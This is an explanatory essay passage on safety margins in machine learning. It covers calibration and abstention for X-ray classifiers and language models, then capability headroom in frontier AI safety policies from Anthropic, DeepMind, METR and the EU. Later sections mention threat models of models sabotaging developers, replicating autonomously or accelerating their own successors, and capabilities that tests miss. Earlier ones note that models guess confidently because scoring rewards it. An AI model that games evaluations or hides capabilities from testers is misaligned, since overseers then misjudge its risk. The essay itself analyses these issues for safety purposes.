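The required radius doesn't have to be the same for every picture. Both methods already calculate a separate radius for each one, so a developer could require a large radius for a pedestrian who fills half the frame and a small one for a distant road. Some training methods already vary the requirement to a degree. The one that Hu and colleagues use adjusts the required lead according to which label is the runner-up. For text, *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts the rate at which smoothing deletes parts of the input.

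Smoothing makes it harder to choose σ separately for each image, because the proof compares two Gaussian noise distributions with the same σ. If σ depended on the image, the shifted image could have a different σ from the original, and *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*) would no longer follow.

The larger difficulty is deciding what each picture's radius should be. It must be smaller than the distance to the nearest picture with a different correct answer. People could estimate that distance by hand for a few hundred test pictures. For a new picture of an empty road, finding it requires working out which small changes would make a child appear in the picture, and a network that could do this would have little need for the certificate. Rounding errors and a single dead pixel in a close-up don't raise this problem, because they are too small to add or remove a pedestrian.

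## Abstaining when confidence is low

A certified radius guarantees that an answer is stable, whether or not it is right. Designers can also try to catch wrong answers through *abstention*, where a model declines to answer or hands the case to a person or another system. Suppose a hospital uses a network to sort chest X-rays into "normal" and "needs attention". If the network is only 60 percent confident about an X-ray, a radiologist reads it instead. A cautious hospital could require 95 or 99 percent confidence, which looks like adding a safety factor. How much protection this gives depends on how closely the network's confidence matches how often it is right.

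### Calibration error

A network has perfect calibration if, for every confidence level *p*,

probability of being right, given a confidence of *p* = *p*

The statistician A. P. Dawid set the same standard in 1982 for weather forecasters who predict the chance of rain.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a network is from this standard. The developer sorts test cases into bins by confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

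ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

The table works this out for 1,000 X-rays, with invented numbers.

| Confidence | X-rays | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.028 |

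The ECE is only 0.045, but even in the bottom row, which has the smallest gap (0.04), the network is wrong on 7 percent of X-rays when its confidence implies 3 percent. The actual error rate is 2.3 times the implied one, and that ratio matters more than the gap when choosing a safety factor.

A network can also be calibrated on average but badly overconfident about one group of patients. Suppose it gives a confidence of 0.9 to 1,000 X-rays, 900 of adults and 100 of children. It is right about 846 of the adults (94 percent) and 54 of the children (54 percent). Although it is little better than a coin toss for children, its overall accuracy is 90 percent, so it is perfectly calibrated at 0.9.

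A well-calibrated confidence score isn't necessarily useful. A network that gives every X-ray a confidence of 0.85 and is right on 85 percent of them has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its scores don't help the radiologist choose which ones to check. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0 percent confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right and always reports 0 percent has the largest error possible.

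### Chow's rule

Let *c*(review) be the cost of having a radiologist read an X-ray and *c*(error) the cost of a wrong answer. If the network is right with probability *p*, letting it answer has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*(error). If the radiologist never makes mistakes, handing the X-ray over costs *c*(review). Handing over is therefore cheaper when

1 − *p* > *c*(review) / *c*(error)

This is *Chow's rule*, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. It works like the cost-based threshold for braking, except that the system can also avoid the decision by asking for a review. If an error is as bad as 15 reviews, the radiologist should read every X-ray on which the network's chance of being wrong is above 1/15, meaning its confidence is below about 0.93.

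Radiologists make mistakes too. If they get a share *r* of the X-rays wrong, handing one over costs *c*(review) + *r* × *c*(error), and the condition becomes

1 − *p* > *c*(review) / *c*(error) + *r*

With an *r* of 5 percent, the confidence threshold drops from 0.93 to 0.88. How cautious the network should be therefore depends on how good the fallback is.

### The trade between coverage and error

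Researchers call abstaining when confidence is low *selective classification*. *Coverage* is the share of cases the network answers, and the relevant error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both.

Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a day and the network is now calibrated. It assigns a confidence of 0.99 to 600 of them, 0.95 to 200, 0.90 to 100, 0.70 to 60 and 0.55 to 40. The expected errors in these groups are 6, 10, 10, 18 and 18. The last column of the table shows the number of reviews plus 15 times the number of remaining errors, assuming for now that radiologists are always right.

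| Radiologists read X-rays with a confidence of | Handed over | Coverage | Errors left | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 100% | 62 | 6.2% | 930 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 96% | 44 | 4.6% | 700 |
| 0.70 or less | 100 | 90% | 26 | 2.9% | 490 |
| 0.90 or less | 200 | 80% | 16 | 2.0% | 440 |
| 0.95 or less | 400 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 490 |

Chow's threshold of 0.93 corresponds to the fourth row, which has the lowest total cost. The first 40 reviews prevent 18 errors, or about one for every two reviews. Going from 200 reviews to 400 prevents only 10 more, or one for every 20 reviews, which isn't worth it when an error costs as much as 15 reviews. Even with 400 reviews, 6 errors remain because the network makes them with high confidence and so doesn't abstain.

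### Confidence targets for language models

Language models often guess when they should abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this partly to how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular evaluations it examined gave a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point it would not get by abstaining. Some errors are also statistically expected, even if the training text contains no mistakes. If 20 percent of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished its first stage of training should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

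Their remedy is to put a *confidence target* *t* in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying this by 1 − *t* gives *p* − *t*, so answering has a positive expected score exactly when *p* is above *t*. This is Chow's rule again, with the penalties stated in the question. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 imply penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 0.75 target.

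A penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6 percent and wrong on 76.8 percent. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0 percent and wrong on 20.8 percent, because it declined most of the questions. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

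Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple form of abstention on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers that follow from their published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
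| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per 100 questions. Without it, all four models abstained more as the stated target rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, they all scored below zero, the score a model would get by never answering.

Newer models do better on a similar test. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark of difficult professional knowledge whose main index is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. Its latest ranking puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, according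 to Artificial Analysis. Its index of 46 implies that it answers about 22 percent of the questions wrong and declines only about 10 percent. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would score 68 − 66 = 2, barely more than the 0 it would get by declining every question, although it isn't told about such a penalty in the benchmark. Gemini 4 Carbon isn't among the three most accurate entries, so it is right on at most 66 percent and wrong on at most about 12, and would score at least 30 with the same penalty.

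The benchmark's *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. For Fable 5.1, it is about 69 percent (22 out of 32). A low rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly, since a model that declined every question would score 0. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

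### Whether models follow the number

If a hospital raises the target in its instructions from 0.75 to 0.9 for safety, this helps only if the model becomes more cautious in response. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open language models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a target of 0.75, they abstained on 20 percent of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it reduced it by less than one percentage point with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

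The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Moon told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be right, stated the target, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models only had to compare two numbers, but they scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly.

The four leading models did respond to the target, so some of this is probably a weakness of small models. But larger models don't follow the target exactly either. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions at a target of 10 percent.

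A person reading the answers can't reliably catch the wrong ones by looking for doubtful wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75 percent of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time and unhedged ones 40 percent. By these figures, handing off every hedged answer would remove about 17 percent of the answers and lower the error rate only from about 44 percent to 40. Asking the model to state its confidence helps in some cases, but *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that confidence often stayed high on wrong answers. In one DeepSeek setting, average confidence was nearly the same on right and wrong answers.

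A model's internal probabilities can be more informative than its wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) calculated GPT-4o's confidence from its internal scores for the possible answers and then calibrated it. This confidence closely tracked how often the model was wrong. It also predicted when GPT-4o abstained on its own, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or the other factors tested. Developers who want a threshold they can raise should therefore probably compute the confidence and apply the threshold outside the model, where raising it can never lead to more answers.

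### Questions with no answer

Some questions have no right answer to give, so a calibrated model would abstain on them at any target above zero. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets. One example asks how much medicine to give a dog at a certain dose per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. The questions fall into six groups:

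- the answer is unknown to anyone
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the background leaves out a necessary fact
- the user's intention is unclear

The researchers also took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted the information needed to solve them. They tested 20 models and measured *recall*, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. A smaller language model graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time.

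Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical set. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights abstained about equally well. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24 percent on average. Abstention worsened even on mathematics, where the same training improved ordinary accuracy. The model often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

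The reasoning models' working often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that such models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards only correct final answers teaches models to always give one. Instructions describing when to abstain improved recall without causing many needless abstentions, though the researchers doubt that this fixes the underlying problem. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

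### Unfamiliar cases

Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, gave image classifiers increasingly distorted pictures. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew, for every method of estimating uncertainty they tested. Good calibration on ordinary pictures usually didn't carry over to distorted ones.

Moon found a recent counterpart in language models. He asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the response to a calibrated probability, and applied the threshold outside the model. This clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a target of 0.5 when the calibration questions were of the same kind as the test questions. But it did worse than the line at a target of 0.75 when he calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and tested it on another that included many obscure subjects. Both sets consisted of short factual questions,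 so the shift was fairly mild compared with moving to a new hospital or a new country.

Confidence can be misleading where training examples are sparse, even without a general shift. Suppose a classifier separates pedestrians from cars using only the ratio of an object's height to its width. Pedestrians in the training data have a ratio of about 2.5 and cars about 0.8. Training puts the boundary at 1.6, and the lead in raw score for "pedestrian" is 3 × (ratio − 1.6). A typical car then gets a lead of −2.4, which softmax turns into 92 percent confidence in "car". A person lying in the road has a ratio of perhaps 0.25 and gets a lead of −4.05, or 98 percent confidence in "car". The confidence is higher for the person than for the actual car because the person's ratio is further from the boundary.

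The training data contain nothing with a ratio near 0.25, and Varshney and Alemzadeh distrust distance from the boundary in such cases. They recommend that a human reviewer always examine cases with a rare combination of features, whatever the confidence. This requires a separate measure of how unusual a case is, which a confidence threshold doesn't provide. A threshold of 0.95 would send the typical car to the reviewer and let the classifier decide on the person in the road.

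### A safety valve or extra strength

Abstention works much like a boiler's safety valve, which lets out steam when the pressure gets too high. The valve doesn't make the boiler's walls any stronger, but it keeps the pressure below what they can bear. Similarly, abstaining doesn't make the network better at reading difficult X-rays, but the hospital stops relying on it for them, so demand falls while capacity stays the same.

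Hansson lists safety factors and *negative feedback* as separate principles of safe design. Negative feedback shuts a system down when something goes wrong. His examples are the safety valve and the dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver falls asleep. Varshney and Alemzadeh make a similar distinction for machine learning, classifying abstention as "safe fail", separate from the safety reserves they define.

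Comparing abstention to a boiler's relief valve can overstate how reliable abstention is. The valve's spring responds to the actual pressure, and a crack in the boiler wall doesn't stop it from opening. But a network's confidence comes from the same weights as its answer, so one flaw can produce both a wrong answer and the high confidence that prevents a review.

But abstention can still include a safety margin if the confidence threshold is higher than the costs alone would justify. In the hospital example, the costs allow the network to answer when its chance of error is at most 1/15. If the designer suspects that the true chance may be up to three times the reported chance, they can apply the factor *k* from the braking example. Setting *k* to 3 lets the network answer only when the reported chance is at most 1/45, which raises the threshold from 0.93 to 0.98.

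The higher bar also sends the 200 X-rays with a confidence of 0.95 to the radiologists. If the network's confidence is accurate, this wastes the equivalent of 50 reviews a day, the difference between the last two rows of the coverage table. If the true chance of error is three times as high, those X-rays contain 30 errors instead of 10, and preventing them is worth 450 reviews but takes only 200. The hospital accepts a small daily loss to protect against an error in its own estimate, much as a builder accepts the expense of extra steel.

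A higher confidence threshold acts as a safety factor against errors of limited size in the network's confidence. It doesn't help with the person lying in the road, because the network reports only a 2 percent chance of having misclassified them. Unlike extra steel, a higher threshold protects patients only if the radiologists can handle the cases it sends them.

### When the reviewers are overloaded

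Suppose the hospital's radiologists can carefully read 500 X-rays a day and get 1 percent of them wrong. With a confidence threshold of 0.93, the network sends them 200 a day, so the review team has a safety factor of 500/200 = 2.5. Raising the threshold to 0.98 gives the network more reserve but sends the radiologists 400 X-rays a day, which reduces their safety factor to 1.25.

With a factor of 1.25, the team would practically never be overloaded if each of the 1,000 X-rays independently had a 40 percent chance of going to review. The daily number sent to review would have a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 15, so the 100 spare places would cover more than 6 standard deviations.

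Abstentions aren't independent, however. One morning an update to the X-ray machines slightly changes the contrast of every picture. The network's confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.95 on 300 X-rays, and from 0.95 to 0.85 on another 200. Assume the lower confidence is accurate. With the threshold at 0.98, the network now hands over 700 X-rays. The radiologists hurry, and their error rate rises to 5 percent.

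| | Bar | Handed over | Safety factor of the review team | Network's errors | Radiologists' errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.93 | 200 | 2.5 | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Ordinary day | 0.98 | 400 | 1.25 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| After the update | 0.93 | 400 | 1.25 | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| After the update | 0.98 | 700 | 0.71 | 3 | 35 | 38 |

The higher bar prevents 8 errors on an ordinary day and causes 16 extra ones after the update. The result depends on how much hurrying reduces the radiologists' accuracy, but the higher bar does worse once their error rate exceeds about 2.7 percent. If they refuse to hurry, 200 X-rays are left over each day, and after five days 1,000 patients are waiting.

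With the radiologists' errors included, Chow's rule would give a lower confidence threshold on such a day, even though the network has just become less reliable. A 5 percent error rate in review brings the threshold down to 0.88. The lower threshold makes sense because a tired radiologist is little help with a slightly doubtful X-ray, and the time is better spent on the worst cases.

The review team's safety factor is more ordinary than any based on the network's confidence, because the hospital can measure both demand and capacity in X-rays per day. Boiler makers do the same calculation, since a safety valve has to release steam as fast as the boiler can produce it. The hospital should size the team for the worst day it can plausibly foresee, such as the day of a software update, rather than for an average day.

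Varshney and Alemzadeh consider human review suitable only where there is enough time for it. When the system must respond within milliseconds, the only fallback left is something like a dead man's switch, which brings the system to a reasonable stop. Suppose a driver needs 5 seconds to take over a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, which covers about 139 metres in that time. If the network abstains 100 metres before an obstacle, the fallback has a safety factor of 100/139, or about 0.7, however well calibrated the network is.

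## Headroom between measured capability and a danger threshold

Thresholds, certified radii and abstention guard against a model's errors. The developers of *frontier models*, the most capable AI models of their time, also worry about correct answers given to people who could misuse them. If a chatbot can correctly explain to an amateur how to build a biological weapon, better accuracy or calibration would only make it more dangerous.

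Here the roles in the safety factor reverse. The model's capability becomes the demand, because it is what the rest of the world has to withstand. The capacity is the highest capability that society and the developer's safeguards can tolerate. The gap between them is the *capability headroom*. As a ratio, it is

safety factor = danger level / model's capability

If a capability of 10 on some scale would be dangerous and the model scores 4, the safety factor is 2.5. The factor falls as the model becomes more capable. Unlike a bridge authority, which doesn't try to make lorries heavier, the company that calculates this factor is also working hard to increase the capability that lowers it.

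A poor test of a steel rod can give a result that is too high or too low, but a poor test of a model usually misses things the model can do, so the demand looks too small and the safety factor too large. Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, acknowledged in its first policy on catastrophic risks that nobody could set a true upper limit on what such a model can do. A measured capability is therefore a lower bound, although memorised test answers can inflate the score.

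The capacity is even harder to measure because nobody can test a society until it fails, so developers describe it in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined danger levels called *capability thresholds*. One was the ability to "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to take over the whole job of a remote, junior Anthropic researcher. A model that reached a threshold needed stricter safeguards, which raise the capability that society can tolerate.

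More capability isn't always more dangerous. A model that finds holes in software helps attackers but also the people who repair those holes, which is one reason the 2025 policy set no threshold for cyberattacks. But for weapons such as biological ones, Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much as attacks.

### A buffer of six and an interval of four

Anthropic's 2023 policy came closest to a numerical safety factor. Its scale was *effective compute*, roughly how much calculation training a model would have taken without improvements in method. If a company doubles its computing power and finds a training method twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

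Serious tests take time, and a model may keep improving between rounds. Anthropic therefore planned to repeat its tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design tests that a model would fail at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous, and called this sixfold gap a safety buffer.

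Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so that the tests go off at 100. With the worst possible timing, developers test the model at 99 units and find nothing. The next test comes at 396 units and sets off the alarm. The remaining factor is 600/396, or about 1.5. In general, it is the buffer divided by the interval:

6 / 4 = 1.5

This factor of 1.5 happens to match the one used for airliners. Anthropic wanted the buffer to be larger than the interval between tests so that training could continue safely during testing. But the same factor also had to cover mistakes in the tests and errors in the estimate of where danger begins.

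Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2024 had a similar plan, with tests after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company also promised a "safety buffer" but didn't give its size. By the same arithmetic, the buffer would have had to be more than a factor of six in effective compute to leave any margin. In 2025 the company introduced an *alert threshold*, a test result indicating that a model may reach the danger level before the next round of tests. This ties the buffer to the interval between tests, as it should, but still leaves its size to the company's judgement.

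### What the tests can miss

A model's score depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out the most it can do. They can train it further on similar tasks, give it a web browser, or let it try ten times and keep the best attempt. An attacker could do the same, and might also use a technique invented after the test.

Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, measured such techniques on the same scale as the buffer. If a tool raises a model's score from 40 to 50, and scoring 50 without it would take five times the training compute, the tool has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 5. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain of more than 5 on some benchmark, and a few had more than 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

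A gain of 5 is more than three times the remaining 1.5, and a gain of 20 exceeds the whole buffer. This comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because a technique that works well on one benchmark may do little for another task, and testers can apply the techniques they already know. The 2023 policy counted a model as dangerous if further training and tools costing less than 1 percent of its original training could make it dangerous. The buffer was needed for techniques that didn't exist yet or that the testers had left out.

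Anthropic reported in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. The company judged there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, measured one such gap in 2024 with GPT-4. OpenAI's further training of the model after its first release raised its success rate on METR's tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own changes to the software around the model helped less. A developer who had tested only the first version would have missed the gain from further training.

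### One hour as a conservative limit

METR also published an example protocol that year, with a score intended to make buffers easier to state. It sorts tasks into seven levels according to how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 those of 4 to 16 minutes, and so on, with each level four times as long as the one before. The testers add up the model's success rates on all the levels to get a total *L*, then convert it to hours:

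*H* = 4^*L* / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on all the tasks at level 0, on 94, 80, 50 and 10 percent of those at the next four levels, and on none above that. *L* is 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34, and *H* is about 1.7 hours.

METR didn't think the science was good enough to defend a full set of danger levels, but it offered one limit that it considered very conservative. A model that scores below one hour is unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe through autonomous action, even if the developer later builds a version with four times the effective compute. The limit therefore already includes a margin for further training, just as a building code includes some of its caution in a pessimistic value for the strength of steel.

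The score is quite sensitive to elicitation. If a better technique raises the success rate by 25 percentage points at just two levels, *L* rises by 0.5 and *H* doubles, so a model that scored a safe 0.9 hours would then score 1.8. METR judged whether elicitation had gone far enough by asking if another team could quickly and predictably get better results. It also recommended repeating the tasks until the whole 95 percent confidence interval lay below the limit. Repetition reduces random scatter, but it wouldn't reveal a technique that the testers never tried.

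The size of the safety factor also depends on the scale. Suppose danger begins at an *L* of 5, or about 17 hours. The model in METR's example then has a factor of 5/3.34, or 1.5, if the developer divides levels, and a factor of 10 if the developer divides hours. Both describe the same model and the same danger. A rod doesn't have this problem because everyone measures its load as a force. (Whether a model's capability is a single quantity at all is a further question.)

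### How the number disappeared

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. It had found that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish such a buffer and that its techniques couldn't predict one with any confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise explains in its change history that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be. The table shows what replaced the buffer.

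| Policy from | Timing of full assessments | Reserve below the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months | Sixfold in effective compute |
| October 2024 | After a fourfold rise or 6 months of improvements | "Sufficiently far", supported by informal forecasts |
| February 2026, last revised in July | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models | No figure |

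Lengthening the testing interval from three months to six gave the teams time for better tests. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones, and its last round under the old rule had finished three days late. The 2025 version of the policy also allowed for "headroom" in case someone stole a model or modified it in the months after a test, but the company said these effects were very difficult to estimate. It counted improvements made after a test in calendar time because it had no better measure of them.

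The reason for dropping the 6 is hard to dispute. Nobody had shown that 6 was the right number, and a precise figure that nobody can check may create the false sense of security that Elishakoff warned about. Aircraft designers also had little theory behind their 1.5, but they had a fleet with a safe record and could test a new design by breaking a wing. Anthropic had no comparable record or test. However, outsiders can more easily tell when a company misses a fixed number than whether a model is "sufficiently far" from danger.

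Thresholds can move as well as buffers. In 2023, Anthropic required the next level of safeguards if a model reached a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks related to autonomous replication. A year later, it turned this threshold into a checkpoint that called only for more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought that these abilities justified the stricter safeguards. The change may well have been right, and the company explained it publicly. But it resembles the response to early cracks in the shuttle's turbine blades, when officials argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure. A decision to relax a limit is easier to trust when the evidence for it is independent of the wish to continue.

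Besides changing the numbers, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite separated what the company will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, since a company that stopped alone might be overtaken by less careful ones. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company dropped its commitment to pause but didn't lower any existing safeguards. It still promises to delay development in some situations, for example if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

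Anthropic considers its current threshold for automated AI research crossed if either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. It says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds. The 2025 policy had one, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

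### The EU's safety margin

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a July 2025 code of practice, has brought back the term "safety margin". The chapter is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk in terms of a model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. Under Measure 4.1, they must then include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

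The margin must be "appropriate" and take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- the source of the risk may change, for example because the model improves after the assessment
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because the testers didn't bring out everything the model could do
- the safeguards may not work as well as expected, for example because someone gets around them

There is no number, but the list is a good description of what a number would have to cover. The first two uncertainties concern the demand and the third concerns the capacity. Suppose a model's capability grows by a factor of 1.5 before the next assessment, the testers missed another factor of 2, and the safeguards can tolerate only two thirds of what the company assumed. The factor then has to be at least

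1.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.5

All three figures are invented. A company could estimate the second from its own records, as the Code suggests by mentioning the historical accuracy of similar assessments. For each older model, the company would compare the score at release with the best score anyone later got from it. If the later score was usually 1.3 times as high and once 3 times as high, those ratios would be a much better basis for a margin than a general sense of caution. The record would be short compared with the century and a half behind the factors for steel, and newer models might have larger gaps than old ones.

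Signatories have to send the EU's AI Office a report describing the margins they used and the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. The public may see less, because the Code asks companies to publish only summaries, and only as necessary. A regulator could therefore learn what margins companies use well before outside engineers or researchers could compare them.

Outsiders can learn little from most companies' own policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. They also argued that thresholds should include safety margins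 because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

The median score on the part of the assessment covering risk analysis and thresholds was 17 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored only 39 percent there, the lowest such figure for any of the four parts. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and without that definition there is no fixed point from which to measure a margin. These scores measure what companies have committed to on paper, so a company might in practice be more or less careful than its score suggests.

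### Headroom as time

A bridge with a factor of 4 can keep it for decades if the traffic stays the same and someone maintains the steel. Headroom in AI shrinks as developers build better models. If capability doubles every *T* months, a safety factor of *F* lasts

*T* × log₂ *F* months

A factor of 4 is two doublings. METR found that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months more recently. The table uses both rates.

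| Safety factor today | Lasts, at a four-month doubling time | Lasts, at a seven-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.3 months | 4.1 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 13 months | 23 months |

Stating headroom as time also avoids the problem of scale. The model in METR's example had a factor of either 1.5 or 10, depending on whether the developer divided levels or hours, but its successors will reach the danger level on the same date either way. The Code makes some use of this by requiring signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far. They may give the estimate as a range or a probability distribution.

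The safety factor should be large enough to cover the growth in capability during the time a company needs to react. If it takes nine months to test a model, notice a problem and build better safeguards, the factor at the start must be at least 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, if capability doubles every four months. If it doubles every seven months, a factor of about 2.4 is enough. Under a rule that allows six months between assessments, capability can grow by a factor of 2.8 at the faster rate before the next assessment.

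In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, opposes a general halt but wants developers to slow down enough to steer safely. His outline for legislation includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Over that period, capability would normally grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 if it doubles every four months, or 1.2 to 1.3 if it doubles every seven. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which capability would grow by about 8 percent at the faster rate.

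So even the longer wait provides only about as much margin as an airliner's wing has, and only if all progress stops in the meantime. Some progress would continue, because people and older models would keep working. A wait of 60 to 90 days would probably allow a round of tests, but not the building of new safeguards that take nine months. The main benefit may be that the tests happen before the stronger model starts to speed up the development of its own replacement.

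That kind of feedback is the most serious difficulty with expressing headroom as time. Anthropic's current policy illustrates a doubled pace of progress using an example in which effective compute would ordinarily grow ninefold in a year. At that rate, the old sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months and the leftover factor of 1.5 lasts 2.2 months. If AI doubles the pace, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, and the two periods shrink to 4.9 and 1.1 months. A model that speeds up AI research adds to its own load, as the twisting deck at Tacoma Narrows did, and it adds the most when it is closest to the threshold. A company that extrapolates from the past rate would then overestimate the time it has left.

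### Models that outgrow the tests

METR's August 2025 assessment of GPT-5 is an example of headroom in a model still clearly below the danger level. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete tasks about 2 hours and 17 minutes long half the time, with a confidence interval for that length of roughly 1 to 4.5 hours. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by automating AI research, sabotaging its developer or spreading on its own.

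As an illustration, if danger began at tasks of 40 hours, a working week, GPT-5 would have had a safety factor of about 17, or anything from 9 to 40 across the confidence interval. That would be an enormous reserve for a beam. But if the task length that models can handle doubles every four months, new models would use up the reserve in 13 to 21 months, between about September 2026 and May 2027.

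In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the range that METR could measure reliably. Such a result shows only that a model's capability is at least the top of the range, so it gives a maximum for the safety factor, when an engineer needs a minimum. For example, if the tests are reliable up to 20 hours and danger begins at 40, a model that exceeds that range has a safety factor of at most 2. The factor could be 0.5, which would mean the model is already past the danger threshold.

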